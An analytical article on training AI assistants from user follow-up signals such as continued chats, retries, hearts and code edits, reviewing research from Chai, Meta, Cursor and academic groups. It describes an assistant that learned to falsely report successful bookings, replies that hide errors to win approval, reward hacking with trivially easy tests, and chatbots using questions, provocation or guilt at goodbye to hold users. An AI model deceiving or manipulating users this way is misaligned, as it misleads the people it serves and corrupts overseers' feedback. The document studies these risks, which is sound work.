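# How AI assistants can shape the user reactions they are trained on

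## How a user's next move becomes a training label

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Meta AI are general-purpose assistants, while Composer, from the software company Cursor, writes and edits code. Each runs on a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word and can therefore write replies. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on evidence about which replies are better.

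Much of that evidence comes from annotators, people who compare or rate replies under written guidelines. Annotation is slow and expensive (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*), and annotators may not care about the same things as everyday users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

Users provide another kind of evidence without being asked. After a reply, they may thank the assistant, complain, ask for a different answer, continue the conversation or leave, and the product can log all of this. A follow-up signal is anything a user does after a reply that a developer records as evidence about the reply. These signals are easy to collect and come from the people the assistant is meant to serve. However, a reply can get a good reaction by influencing the user as well as by answering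 well.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a person's prompt asks an assistant why cell C4 of a spreadsheet shows an error. The assistant replies that the formula divides by B4, which is empty and needs a number. Reading this reply puts the person in a new user state, meaning what they believe, feel and notice after reading the reply and before reacting to it. They now believe B4 caused the error, are probably relieved, and may not notice that the cell below has the same problem. Their reaction is to fill in B4 and, when the error disappears, type "Thanks, that fixed it". Software then turns the message into a label, which is a number or category used in training. Here the label is 1 for a good reply, while a complaint would have given 0. The developer uses the label to update the model.

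The product's logs record the prompt, the reply and the user's reaction, and developers derive the label from them. The logs don't directly record the user's state, so developers can only guess at it from what the user does next.

The update usually relies on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Each of the model's outputs receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reply about B4 scores 0.8 and a vaguer reply to the same question scores 0.3, the update makes the first more likely relative to the second. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the model under training the policy.

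The numbers often come from a second model. A user reacts only to the reply that the product actually sent, while training needs scores for a great many replies that no user has read. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the label that a reply will get. Irvine and colleagues write theirs as a probability:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, earlier messages)

Here rᵢ is the i-th reply in a conversation and yᵢ is its label. The reward model learns from logged examples by minimizing a standard penalty, which *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives for signals from users who chat with Meta's AI characters: −[s log u + (1 − s) log(1 − u)], where s is the label and u is the predicted probability that the label is 1. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a prediction of 0.9 is about 0.1 if the label is 1 and about 2.3 if it is 0, so the reward model improves by matching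 what users did. Neither formula includes the user state.

Developers have used reward models in at least three ways. In Irvine and colleagues' system, the chatbot drafted several replies, four by default, and the product sent the one with the highest score, without any change to the chatbot's weights. Nie and colleagues used scores to select good replies from a pool of candidates, then trained the next model on those replies. Han and colleagues used a reward model for user reactions as one of the rewards in reinforcement learning, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

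On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. It matters because a model's mistakes change with each update, and old logs show the mistakes of an old model. Nie and colleagues tested a similar idea by training the same starting model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live comparison, the model trained on the newer prompts got 10.6% more engagement per active user. Results like this push developers towards a short loop, in which users react to a model, developers update it using those reactions, and the new version goes out to users again.

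### The label rules

A label rule defines which user reactions mark a reply as good or bad. The rules below are all crude, and several of the researchers who use them say so. Pang, Roller and colleagues, whose work on Meta's BlenderBot chatbot is the source of several rules, call theirs coarse proxies for quality.

The simplest label is based on whether the user continues the conversation. Irvine and colleagues treat a reply as good if the user sends at least K more messages after it, so the last K replies in a conversation count as bad and the earlier ones as good. With K = 2, a chat of ten replies yields eight good labels and two bad. (Their printed formula puts one reply in both groups, but the text around it makes the intention clear.) Nie and colleagues use a similar label, which depends on whether the user continues within ten minutes. Both methods label a complete answer as bad if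 the user gets it and closes the app.

A regeneration, also called a retry, is a user's request for a new answer to the same prompt. Irvine and colleagues label a reply 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 otherwise. This label can contradict the continuation label. If a user closes the app without retrying, the last reply gets a 0 for continuation and a 1 for regeneration. Irvine and colleagues also tried a combined label, which is 1 only if the conversation continues and the user does not retry.

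Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the user's next message to label the assistant's reply. Under one of their rules, the reply is good if the user writes back at least k words, with k set at 5 or 20. With k = 20, the reply is labeled 0 if the user answers "ok" and 1 if the user answers with a thirty-word story about their weekend. They concede that a thirty-word tirade against the assistant would also produce a 1.

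Another of their rules labels a reply by the sentiment of the user's next message. A separate model trained on tweets classifies that message as positive, neutral or negative. The stricter version labels the reply 1 if the message is positive and at least five words long; a looser one also accepts neutral messages, and a third looks for joy. The minimum length is there because the classifiers struggle with very short messages, and because a short answer may show that the user has lost interest. Under the stricter version, a reply followed by "Thanks, that fixed it" (four words) is labeled 0, while one followed by "Thanks, that fixed the formula" (five words) is labeled 1 if the classifier rates the message positive.

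Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and 4.8% repeated it without any. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. An assistant trained on the text of such messages alone would therefore get far more corrective feedback than praise.

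Sorting messages this way is error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, marked every user turn after the first in 109 conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. On conversations that two of them marked, their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task matched the human labels 55% of the time. The researchers also found that some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused, so positive feedback can follow a bad reply.

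With coding assistants, the user's next move is often an edit. For code completion, where the program suggests the next few lines as a person types, the natural label is whether the user accepts the suggestion. In RLinf's software guide, *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, pressing Tab within ten seconds counts as accepting, and doing nothing or typing something else counts as rejecting. For larger changes, the label can be whether the code stays. A persistence rule would give a 1 if a function the assistant wrote is still in the codebase after a set period, and a 0 if the programmer deleted it before then. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports such a measure for Composer, along with the rate at which users send a dissatisfied follow-up, but does not give the time window or the formula that turns user behaviour into reward.

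Thumbs up and thumbs down are the most explicit signals, and the easiest to mistake for a considered judgment. Developers usually train one predictor per button. The thumbs-up predictor treats a click as 1 and no click as 0, so a reply gets a 0 when a user likes it but moves on without clicking. Star ratings work in much the same way. Irvine and colleagues' app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and counted a reply as good if it reached a chosen number of stars.

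Han and colleagues chose the heart-shaped Love reaction in Meta AI as their signal. Because users attach it to only about one message in a thousand, the researchers built a training set of a million replies, a tenth of which had a Love reaction. They write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". They then checked their choice against retention, measured by whether a new user was still active in the second week. Users whose share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is a correlation, and happy users may be more likely both to click hearts and to stay.

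### Who trains on these signals

Chat products have used people's next moves as training labels for several years. Irvine and colleagues used 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app where people chat with fictional characters, each with a record of how many messages followed and whether the user retried. They openly aimed to hold users' attention, and live tests showed longer conversations and better retention. The same year, Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million BlenderBot replies. They had the chatbot draft twenty replies and a reward model choose among them, and found that some labeling rules led to more controversial or unfriendly replies.

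Meta's later work is closer to its main products. Han and colleagues used live Meta AI traffic to test models trained on Love reactions. In September 2025, Jin and colleagues proposed that future models should routinely learn from ordinary user conversations, though their experiments used WildChat and simulated users rather than a live service. One of their two methods rewrites an unsatisfactory reply based on the user's complaint and trains the model to prefer the rewrite. The other scores candidate replies against a summary of what that user has liked.

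Nie and colleagues describe fifteen successive models for AI characters, eight of which Meta deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. They built predictors for five signals, including continuation, Love, thumbs up and thumbs down. Their work is limited evidence of training on user reactions, because annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. The team used only the continuation and thumbs-up predictors, and only as extra scores for choosing training replies, because it judged the signals too easy to exploit as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

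Of these developers, Cursor describes the fastest loop. It began with Tab, its code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor described this process in September 2025, according to Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025). It has since extended the method to Composer, as described in a post that *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates to March 26. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version, turn the users' responses into rewards, adjust the weights, check the result on a set of tests and release it. The cycle takes about five hours, so all or almost all of the data is on-policy, meaning it comes from the same version of the model that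 is being trained.

Cursor's own figures for Composer 1.5 show that edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. In the post that reports these figures, Cursor also admits that Composer learned to avoid some negative labels.

Academic groups are building tools for the same purpose. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 examples of user feedback from WildChat and trained a general reward model on them, without any annotators' comparisons. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains directly on the text of follow-up messages, without a reward model.

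The live products described here belong to three companies, Chai, Meta and Cursor, and their accounts don't show how far other developers also use reactions as training labels. The companies give different weight to users' reactions, but at all three the reaction, such as a continued chat, a retry, a heart or a deleted function, comes after the user has read the reply or seen its work, so the reply has already affected the user by the time the product records the label.

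## Why the label rewards influence as well as good answers

Because a reply earns its label by way of the user's state, the chance of a positive label is a sum over the states that the reply might produce:

E[y | r] = Σᵤ P(u | r) × P(y = 1 | u)

Here r is the reply, u is one possible user state, and y is the label, which is either 1 or 0. The expected label, E[y | r], is therefore the chance that y is 1 given the reply. P(u | r) is the chance that the reply puts the user in state u, and P(y = 1 | u) is the chance that someone in that state reacts in a way that counts as good. Both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the earlier conversation, which the formula omits for brevity.

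The reply appears only in the first factor, so it can change the label only by changing how often users end up in each state. A correct answer raises the sum because users whose problem is solved tend to react well. A wrong answer that looks correct also raises it, because it produces many of the same states, at least until the user finds out.

### A worked example

Take the spreadsheet question again, and suppose that only one feature of the user's state matters, which is whether they have noticed an error in the reply. Users who notice no error react positively 80% of the time, and users who notice one do so 20% of the time. (Some satisfied people leave without a word, and some say thanks out of politeness.)

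The assistant could give any of three replies. Reply A shows its reasoning cell by cell. It is wrong 30% of the time, and users can always see where. Reply B is also wrong 30% of the time, but it gives only a confident conclusion, so users notice one error in three. Reply C shows its reasoning as A does but is wrong only 10% of the time.

| Reply | Wrong | Errors that users notice | Users who notice an error | Expected label |
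|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | all | 30% | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| B | 30% | one in three | 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| C | 10% | all | 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |

B scores 0.12 higher than A without being right any more often. B and C tie because 10% of users notice an error in either case. Collecting a million labels for each would still show no difference between them. A better reward model would not help either, since a perfect one would predict 0.74 for both.

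With these numbers, the expected label is 0.8 − 0.6 × (error rate × share of errors noticed), so it depends only on the product of the two rates. A reply that was wrong half the time, but whose users noticed only one error in ten, would score 0.77 and beat C. Hiding errors also reduces the reward for accuracy. If users notice every error, cutting the error rate by ten percentage points adds 0.06 to the expected label. If they notice one in three, the same improvement adds 0.02.

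Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of a reply by exp(5 × expected label) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The model starts out writing A and B equally often. Because B's expected label is 0.12 higher than A's, each round multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(5 × 0.12), or about 1.8. B's share goes from 50% to 65% after one round, 77% after two and 95% after five. Over the five rounds, the share of positive reactions rises from 68% to 73%, which would look like progress on a product dashboard, while the error rate stays at 30%.

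If the model can also write C, every round multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. A model that starts out writing B nine times as often as C will still do so after a hundred rounds. On hard questions, the model probably writes B more often than C, because it may lack the knowledge to be right but needs none to leave out the reasoning.

These figures are invented, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with much the same structure. Simulated users, played by the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, asked an assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. When the assistant mentioned the error, users tended to give negative feedback. During training, the assistant learned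 to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should make the trip at all, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. The experiment is good evidence of what training does when users react this way, but because the users were simulated, it is weaker evidence of how often real people do.

### Why short-sighted training does not help

Influencing people usually sounds like a long-term strategy, which suggests training the model to ignore future rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so an action gets credit only for its immediate reward.

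*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to prevent reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In one test, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write trivially easy tests. When the researchers instead scored each step separately, using an overseer's judgment of how useful the step would be later, the model stopped doing this. Easy tests had raised the reward only at the next step, and the new scoring did not count that reward toward the test-writing step.

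Reply B is rewarded sooner. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from the environment. By that definition, the reply, its effect on the user and the user's reaction all belong to one step, and the label is that step's reward. The immediate reward therefore includes the whole sum over user states, so setting γ to zero leaves the scores at 0.62 and 0.74.

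Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say an agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Their training method removes the agent's control incentive over later states and rewards, but not over the reward for its current step. They accept that the method therefore cannot cure sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

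Myopic training would still remove some steering. Suppose an assistant flatters a user in its first reply, and this makes the user react more favorably to its fifth. With the discount factor γ set to zero, the first reply gets no credit for the fifth reply's label.

Even the protection from myopic training depends on how the label is defined. Irvine and colleagues' continuation label looks several messages ahead, so a myopic learner still gets credit for whatever kept the user talking. Farquhar and colleagues warn against this and require that the overseer's judgment not depend on the observed consequences of an action, which a follow-up signal always is. When they relaxed this requirement, multi-step reward hacking could return despite the myopic training.

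### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A model that has an incentive to steer users will not necessarily do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner performs the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

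"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is mainly about changes that a system causes in its own future inputs or users. Its example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away. A myopic algorithm can keep that incentive hidden, because losing those readers improves only later scores. The paper's simulations showed that adding a second, outer training loop can reveal it. B's advantage over A has no such delay, so any method that scores replies by their labels reveals the incentive.

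A model can also show a behaviour without having an incentive for it, as Krueger and colleagues point out. For example, it may write confident, unexplained answers because it learned from text full of them.

They suggest that a model may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little data, chance or a stronger competing incentive. For an assistant that learns from follow-up signals, the obstacles are mostly practical.

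One is a lack of exploration. Training can raise the probability of B only if the model sometimes writes B and users react to it. Under the update rule above, a model that writes B once in a thousand replies and A otherwise reaches 2% B after five rounds, 29% after ten and 89% after fifteen. Rarity therefore delays the change, but prevents it only if B never appears in the data. Williams and colleagues started from a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well in three of their four settings, and their method explored only through random variation in the model's replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

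Old logs are another obstacle because, when a different model wrote the logged replies, no user has reacted to the new model's own way of hiding errors. For one method of learning from user messages, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the update computed from logs differs from the one fresh replies would give by at most 2G × D. G is the largest update that any single position in a reply can cause. D measures how far the logged text differs from what the model would now write, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At D = 1 the limit tells us nothing new, since two updates of size at most G can never differ by more than 2G.

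When the logs come from an older model, training on them thus reflects the current model's incentives less accurately, but that doesn't make it safe. The older model may have written many replies like B, and training on the logs would then reward them. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training, in which the learner trains on data it did not generate through live interaction, as a common but potentially brittle way to hide incentives. Cursor's five-hour loop for its Composer model removes this gap between the model and the logs, because nearly all the reactions are to the current version.

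Competing rewards can also outweigh the incentive. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses a simulated user's next message to give the agent credit for the messages just before it, but keeps verified task completion as the main objective. An assistant that falsely confirmed a booking might earn some credit for a pleased reply, but it would lose the reward for finishing the task. This works only when software can check the result, and few conversations come with such a check. A reward for correctness alone would not close the gap between A and B, since they are wrong equally often.

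### How training methods pass the incentive on

A product can choose the best of several drafts without training the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot writes A and B equally often and a perfect reward model picks the best of four drafts, the default in Irvine and colleagues' system. The user sees B unless all four drafts are A, so B appears 94% of the time, nearly as often as after five rounds of training. If only 1% of drafts are B, the user sees B 4% of the time with four drafts and 18% of the time with twenty, the number Pang and colleagues used. Selection can't produce a reply that the chatbot would never draft, and its effect ends when the product stops using it.

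The effect lasts if developers train on the results. Jin and colleagues do this by pairing better candidate replies with worse ones, based on their scores, and training on the pairs.

With binary labels, training reinforces a kind of reply more when it gets positive labels more often. Of every hundred A replies, on average 62 get a positive label and 38 a negative one. For B the figures are 74 and 26. If each positive label raises a reply's probability by one unit and each negative label lowers it by one, A's net increase is 24 units and B's is 48. Williams and colleagues used a method of this kind, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, without side-by-side comparisons. They repeated it over several rounds, each time collecting new conversations with the latest model. They argue that manipulation should not depend on the method, because its root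 cause is the imperfect feedback. Their preliminary runs with a variant of another algorithm, Expert Iteration, gave similar results. They expect stronger optimizers to make manipulation more effective.

Policy gradients are the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, and the exponential rule in the example is an idealized version of them. They raise the probability of a sampled reply in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline, usually close to the average. With A and B equally common, the average score is 0.68, so B's replies get +0.06 and A's get −0.06. The update depends only on the scores, so it is the same whether B's extra 0.12 came from accuracy or concealment. Unlike selection, repeated policy-gradient updates can move a model far from where it started, even to replies it almost never drafted at first.

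### Learning from the next message itself

All of these methods reduce the user's reaction to a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, instead uses the wording of the user's next message. The method relies on language models already being fairly good at fixing an answer once someone has told them what was wrong with it.

The method takes a logged exchange, consisting of the conversation so far (x), the assistant's reply and the user's next message (o). It runs the model over the same reply twice, once with only x in its input and once with o added, along with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. For each token wᵢ of the reply, it then compares the two probabilities:

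Aᵢ = log [ π(wᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(wᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here π is the policy (the model being trained) and Aᵢ is the token-level advantage. Aᵢ is positive if the token looks more likely given the user's message and negative if it looks less likely. Training reinforces tokens with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns to imitate a better-informed version of itself.

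In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. If the token "water" had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.06 with it, its advantage would be log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training would make that kind of continuation rarer. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.5 to 0.8, its advantage would be about +0.5. Training would therefore discourage the extra words without discouraging the answer, whereas a single score of 0 for the whole reply could not separate the two.

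Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. The assistant's replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still gained on AlpacaEval and IFEval, though by less, and scored slightly lower on the difficult prompts.

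The researchers also tested the method live on simulated users with fixed tastes, such as a liking for short, casual answers. The judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model's style reversed too.

Later tests by other groups found smaller benefits. Li and colleagues used the method as a baseline on MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 49.17 to 49.56, and the larger Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.81 to 48.69. Both models improved on tasks with short inputs and outputs and got worse when both were long. This was not an exact replication, because Li and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each model's weights, and they were also promoting a rival method. In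 *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found only modest gains from a closely related method on agent tasks, where feedback comes from tools and code as well as from how the task unfolds. They got better results by also training the model to predict the feedback. If developers did this with users' messages, the model would learn to predict how people react to its replies, an ability it would also need in order to steer them.

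None of this tests whether the method rewards steering. In the live experiments, the simulated users were told to judge a reply only against their stated tastes, and the judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so hiding an error would not have helped the model.

The method's effect on the A and B replies depends on what users say next. When A is wrong, the user writes something like "C4 still shows an error". The tokens that blamed the wrong cell then get negative advantages, and the model learns from its mistake. When B is wrong, two users in three don't notice, and they either say thanks or ask about something else. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated messages give advantages close to zero, and occasionally weakly positive ones, particularly on tokens that the model had been unsure about. Thanks would presumably reinforce the reply. In a hundred replies of each kind, users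 would correct all thirty of A's errors but only ten of B's thirty, so training would remove only the errors that users notice.

### Whether it maximizes what users want

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that, under idealized assumptions, the method implicitly maximizes the user's latent reward, meaning how much the user really values a reply, which nobody observes directly. It presents the claim as informal and calls the assumptions strong. If the claim held for replies that steer, it would answer much of the worry about B.

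The proof is in the paper's Appendix A. Write v(x, r, o) for the value to the user when reply r leads to next message o, and v(x, r) for its average over the messages that r draws. The first assumption concerns how people choose what to say next:

p(o | x, r) ∝ p(o | x) × exp(v(x, r, o))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(o | x) describes what users tend to say at this point whatever the reply. The user starts from those general habits and leans towards messages that go with a higher value. The second assumption is that the model, once it sees the next message, behaves as if it had applied Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

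π(r | x, o) ∝ π(r | x) × p(o | x, r)

Adding up the advantages of a reply's tokens gives the advantage of the whole reply. Averaged over the next messages that the reply draws, this comes to:

average advantage = E[ log ( p(o | x, r) / p(o | x) ) ] = v(x, r) − log Z(x, r)

The first equality follows from Bayes' rule and the second from the assumption about users. Z(x, r) is the number that makes the message probabilities add up to 1. The paper concludes that the method maximizes the latent reward up to an additive normalization term.

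This term causes a problem because Z(x, r) depends on the reply. Suppose a reply contains a hidden error that lowers its value by 1 whatever the user says next. Then v(x, r) and log Z(x, r) both fall by 1, so the average advantage doesn't change. Any part of a reply's value that doesn't affect the user's next message cancels out, including the harm from errors that nobody notices.

The middle expression in the formula shows that the average advantage is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares what users say after this reply with what they say in general. It is large when a reply changes the user's next message a lot, for better or worse. In the example, suppose the next message is either thanks or a complaint, with the same chances as the labels. If the model writes A and B equally often, their average advantages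 are nearly equal, at 0.0080 for A and 0.0086 for B. Once B makes up 95% of replies, A's is about 0.03 and B's is about 0.0001, because complaints are now unusual and A draws more of them. Neither result reflects which reply is better for the user.

Steering also breaks the first assumption. In that formula, a reply affects the user's next message only through the reply's value to the user. But a reply that ends by asking the user to say whether it helped may draw more thanks without being more valuable. To allow for this, the general habits p(o | x) would also have to depend on the reply. The average advantage would then contain an extra term for the reply's influence on those habits, and that influence would count as value in the proof.

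The second assumption conflicts with the paper's own example. The complaint about wanting only yes or no is very likely after the long answer and very unlikely after a plain "YES", so by Bayes' rule the long answer should become more probable once the complaint is known. The measured advantages instead penalize the extra words, probably because the instruction to use the future message as a guide leads the model to treat the complaint as a request to do better. This lets the method learn from complaints, but it also means that the proof describes a different procedure from the one the researchers ran. The proof therefore gives no assurance about how the real procedure treats a reply that has shaped the user's next message. The researchers also warn that users' messages may reward evasive or misleading replies, and that the method does not by itself distinguish harmless signals from adversarial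 ones.

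## Prompting replies and longer conversations

A continuation label counts a reply as good if the user sends another message, whatever the reason. People write back because they are enjoying themselves or have thought of a new question, but also because the reply asked them something, held back the part they wanted, annoyed them, or made them feel rude for leaving.

In the spreadsheet example again, one assistant answers that B4 is empty and needs a number. The user fills it in and closes the app, so the label is 0. Another gives the same answer, adds that the cell below has the same fault, and offers to fix that too. Many users say yes and benefit from it. A third says it has found the cause of the error and asks whether the user wants to know it. Almost everyone says yes, so this reply would probably get the highest average label, even though it is the least useful.

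A stricter label removes some of this reward. If a reply counts as good only when the user sends at least two more messages, a question that gets only a "no thanks" is not rewarded. Irvine and colleagues, who worked on the Chai app, got longer conversations by requiring two messages instead of one, but no further gain from requiring more than two. (Their paper gives the size of the improvement only as the placeholder "X%".) But an assistant can easily get two messages if its next reply also ends with a hook.

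### Chai's live tests

The chatbot in these tests was GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, which the team had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The team randomly gave some Chai users the chatbot alone and others the same chatbot with a reward model choosing among its drafts. They compared the average number of messages users sent per conversation over the next twelve hours or more. When a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a second test on groups of at least 10,000 new users and followed them for thirty days.

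Conversations were 51% longer with a reward model trained on 12 million logged replies and the continuation label. If users are equally likely to leave after every reply, the average length of a conversation is 1 divided by that chance. A 10% chance of leaving gives an average of ten messages, and a 6.6% chance gives about fifteen. In this example, only three or four more users in every hundred need to stay after each reply, which would be very hard to see by reading any single reply.

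Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added about 5. Using the reward model to choose among sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%.

The paper's abstract puts the gain in conversation length at up to 70%. The largest gain in the results section is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different version of the chatbot. The abstract also says that the longer conversations translate into more than 30% better retention. The thirty-day test gives little support for that link. It compared three reward models, each trained on a different label, with no reward model at all:

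| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The regeneration label barely lengthened conversations but improved retention by 24.7%, about twice the 12.1% improvement from the continuation label. The combined label improved retention most, by 30.3%, with conversations only 17% longer. Each retention figure has an error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the regeneration and continuation labels is about twice its combined error. That gap is probably real, though one test is limited evidence. The gap between the combined and regeneration labels could easily be chance.

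In an earlier test, the regeneration label had a larger effect on length (21% with 12 million training replies), but this was still less than half the continuation label's 51%. Oddly, the model trained to avoid retries reduced them no more than the model trained on continuation did.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will both talk for longer and come back more often. In their data, longer conversations and more frequent returns did not always go together. One possible reason is that the continuation label favored replies that kept people in the chat without making them want to return. The paper doesn't describe the chosen replies, so it is unclear whether they contained more questions, more cliffhangers or better stories.

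The researchers measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, but not whether users were better off. They didn't ask people whether they had meant to spend that long on the app, or whether they were glad they had. Chai sells entertainment, and many users presumably came for longer chats with fictional characters. But these measures can't distinguish those users from people who had wanted to stop.

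### What the chosen replies were like

Pang and colleagues had a separate classifier for each label choose from BlenderBot's twenty draft replies. They used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to judge whether each chosen reply asked for information, was controversial, was unfriendly, and so on. Its judgments matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. Crowdworkers also compared the chosen replies with those of the original chatbot.

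Some of the results are below. The last column is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| How the system chose the reply | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no choosing | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Most probable draft | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 |
| User replied | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
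| User wrote 20 words or more | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| User's next message was joyful | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

The behaviour rates each come from 200 replies, and the researchers give no significance tests for them. A standard test that treats the groups as independent samples gives a rough idea of the noise. Its p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

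The choice of label clearly changed how provocative the chatbot was. Choosing by "the user replied" gave 24.5% controversial replies and choosing by joy gave 8.5%, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. It is less certain that the continuation label made the chatbot more provocative than the original, which gave 17%. That rise is suggestive, with a p-value of about 0.06, but the full results contain 42 such comparisons with the original chatbot, and about two of them would fall below 0.05 by luck alone. The evidence for the fall with the joy label is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.01.

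The rate of requests for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%, which is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002). Most of the rise probably came from choosing among twenty drafts, because picking the draft that the chatbot itself considered most probable raised the rate to 43% without any user signal. The remaining 4.5 points could be chance.

The finding of no gain in preference is also weak, because the comparison for the continuation label used only 100 pairs. The new reply won 32, the old reply won 33, and 35 were ties. With so few pairs, the comparison could have missed a real advantage or disadvantage of ten points. The other two labels in the table got 200 pairs each, because the researchers collected a second hundred only where the first looked promising.

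Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may provoke the user into responding once more, and that unfriendly ones may antagonize people until they can't resist answering. This is conjecture, which they qualify with "possibly". No user saw the new replies, so we don't know whether the provocative ones would have drawn more messages. The classifier used to score replies was also right only 68% of the time about whether a user had replied, on a balanced test set, and it gave the original chatbot's replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1. The system was therefore choosing among drafts whose scores differed by a few hundredths, where quirks of the classifier could matter as much as anything users did.

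The researchers hope that giving users an improved model and collecting new feedback will correct side effects such as too many questions, but whether it does depends on the label. The continuation label will discourage questions if people stop answering a chatbot that asks too many, but if they keep answering out of habit or politeness, each new round of feedback will encourage more.

### Companion apps that hold users at goodbye

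At most points in a conversation, both a good reply and a hook can get a continuation label of 1. But after a user says goodbye, the considerate reply is to say goodbye back, which usually gets a 0, and most replies that get a 1 delayed the user's departure. A reward model trained on such logs would probably learn to give high scores to replies that use guilt or suspense after a goodbye.

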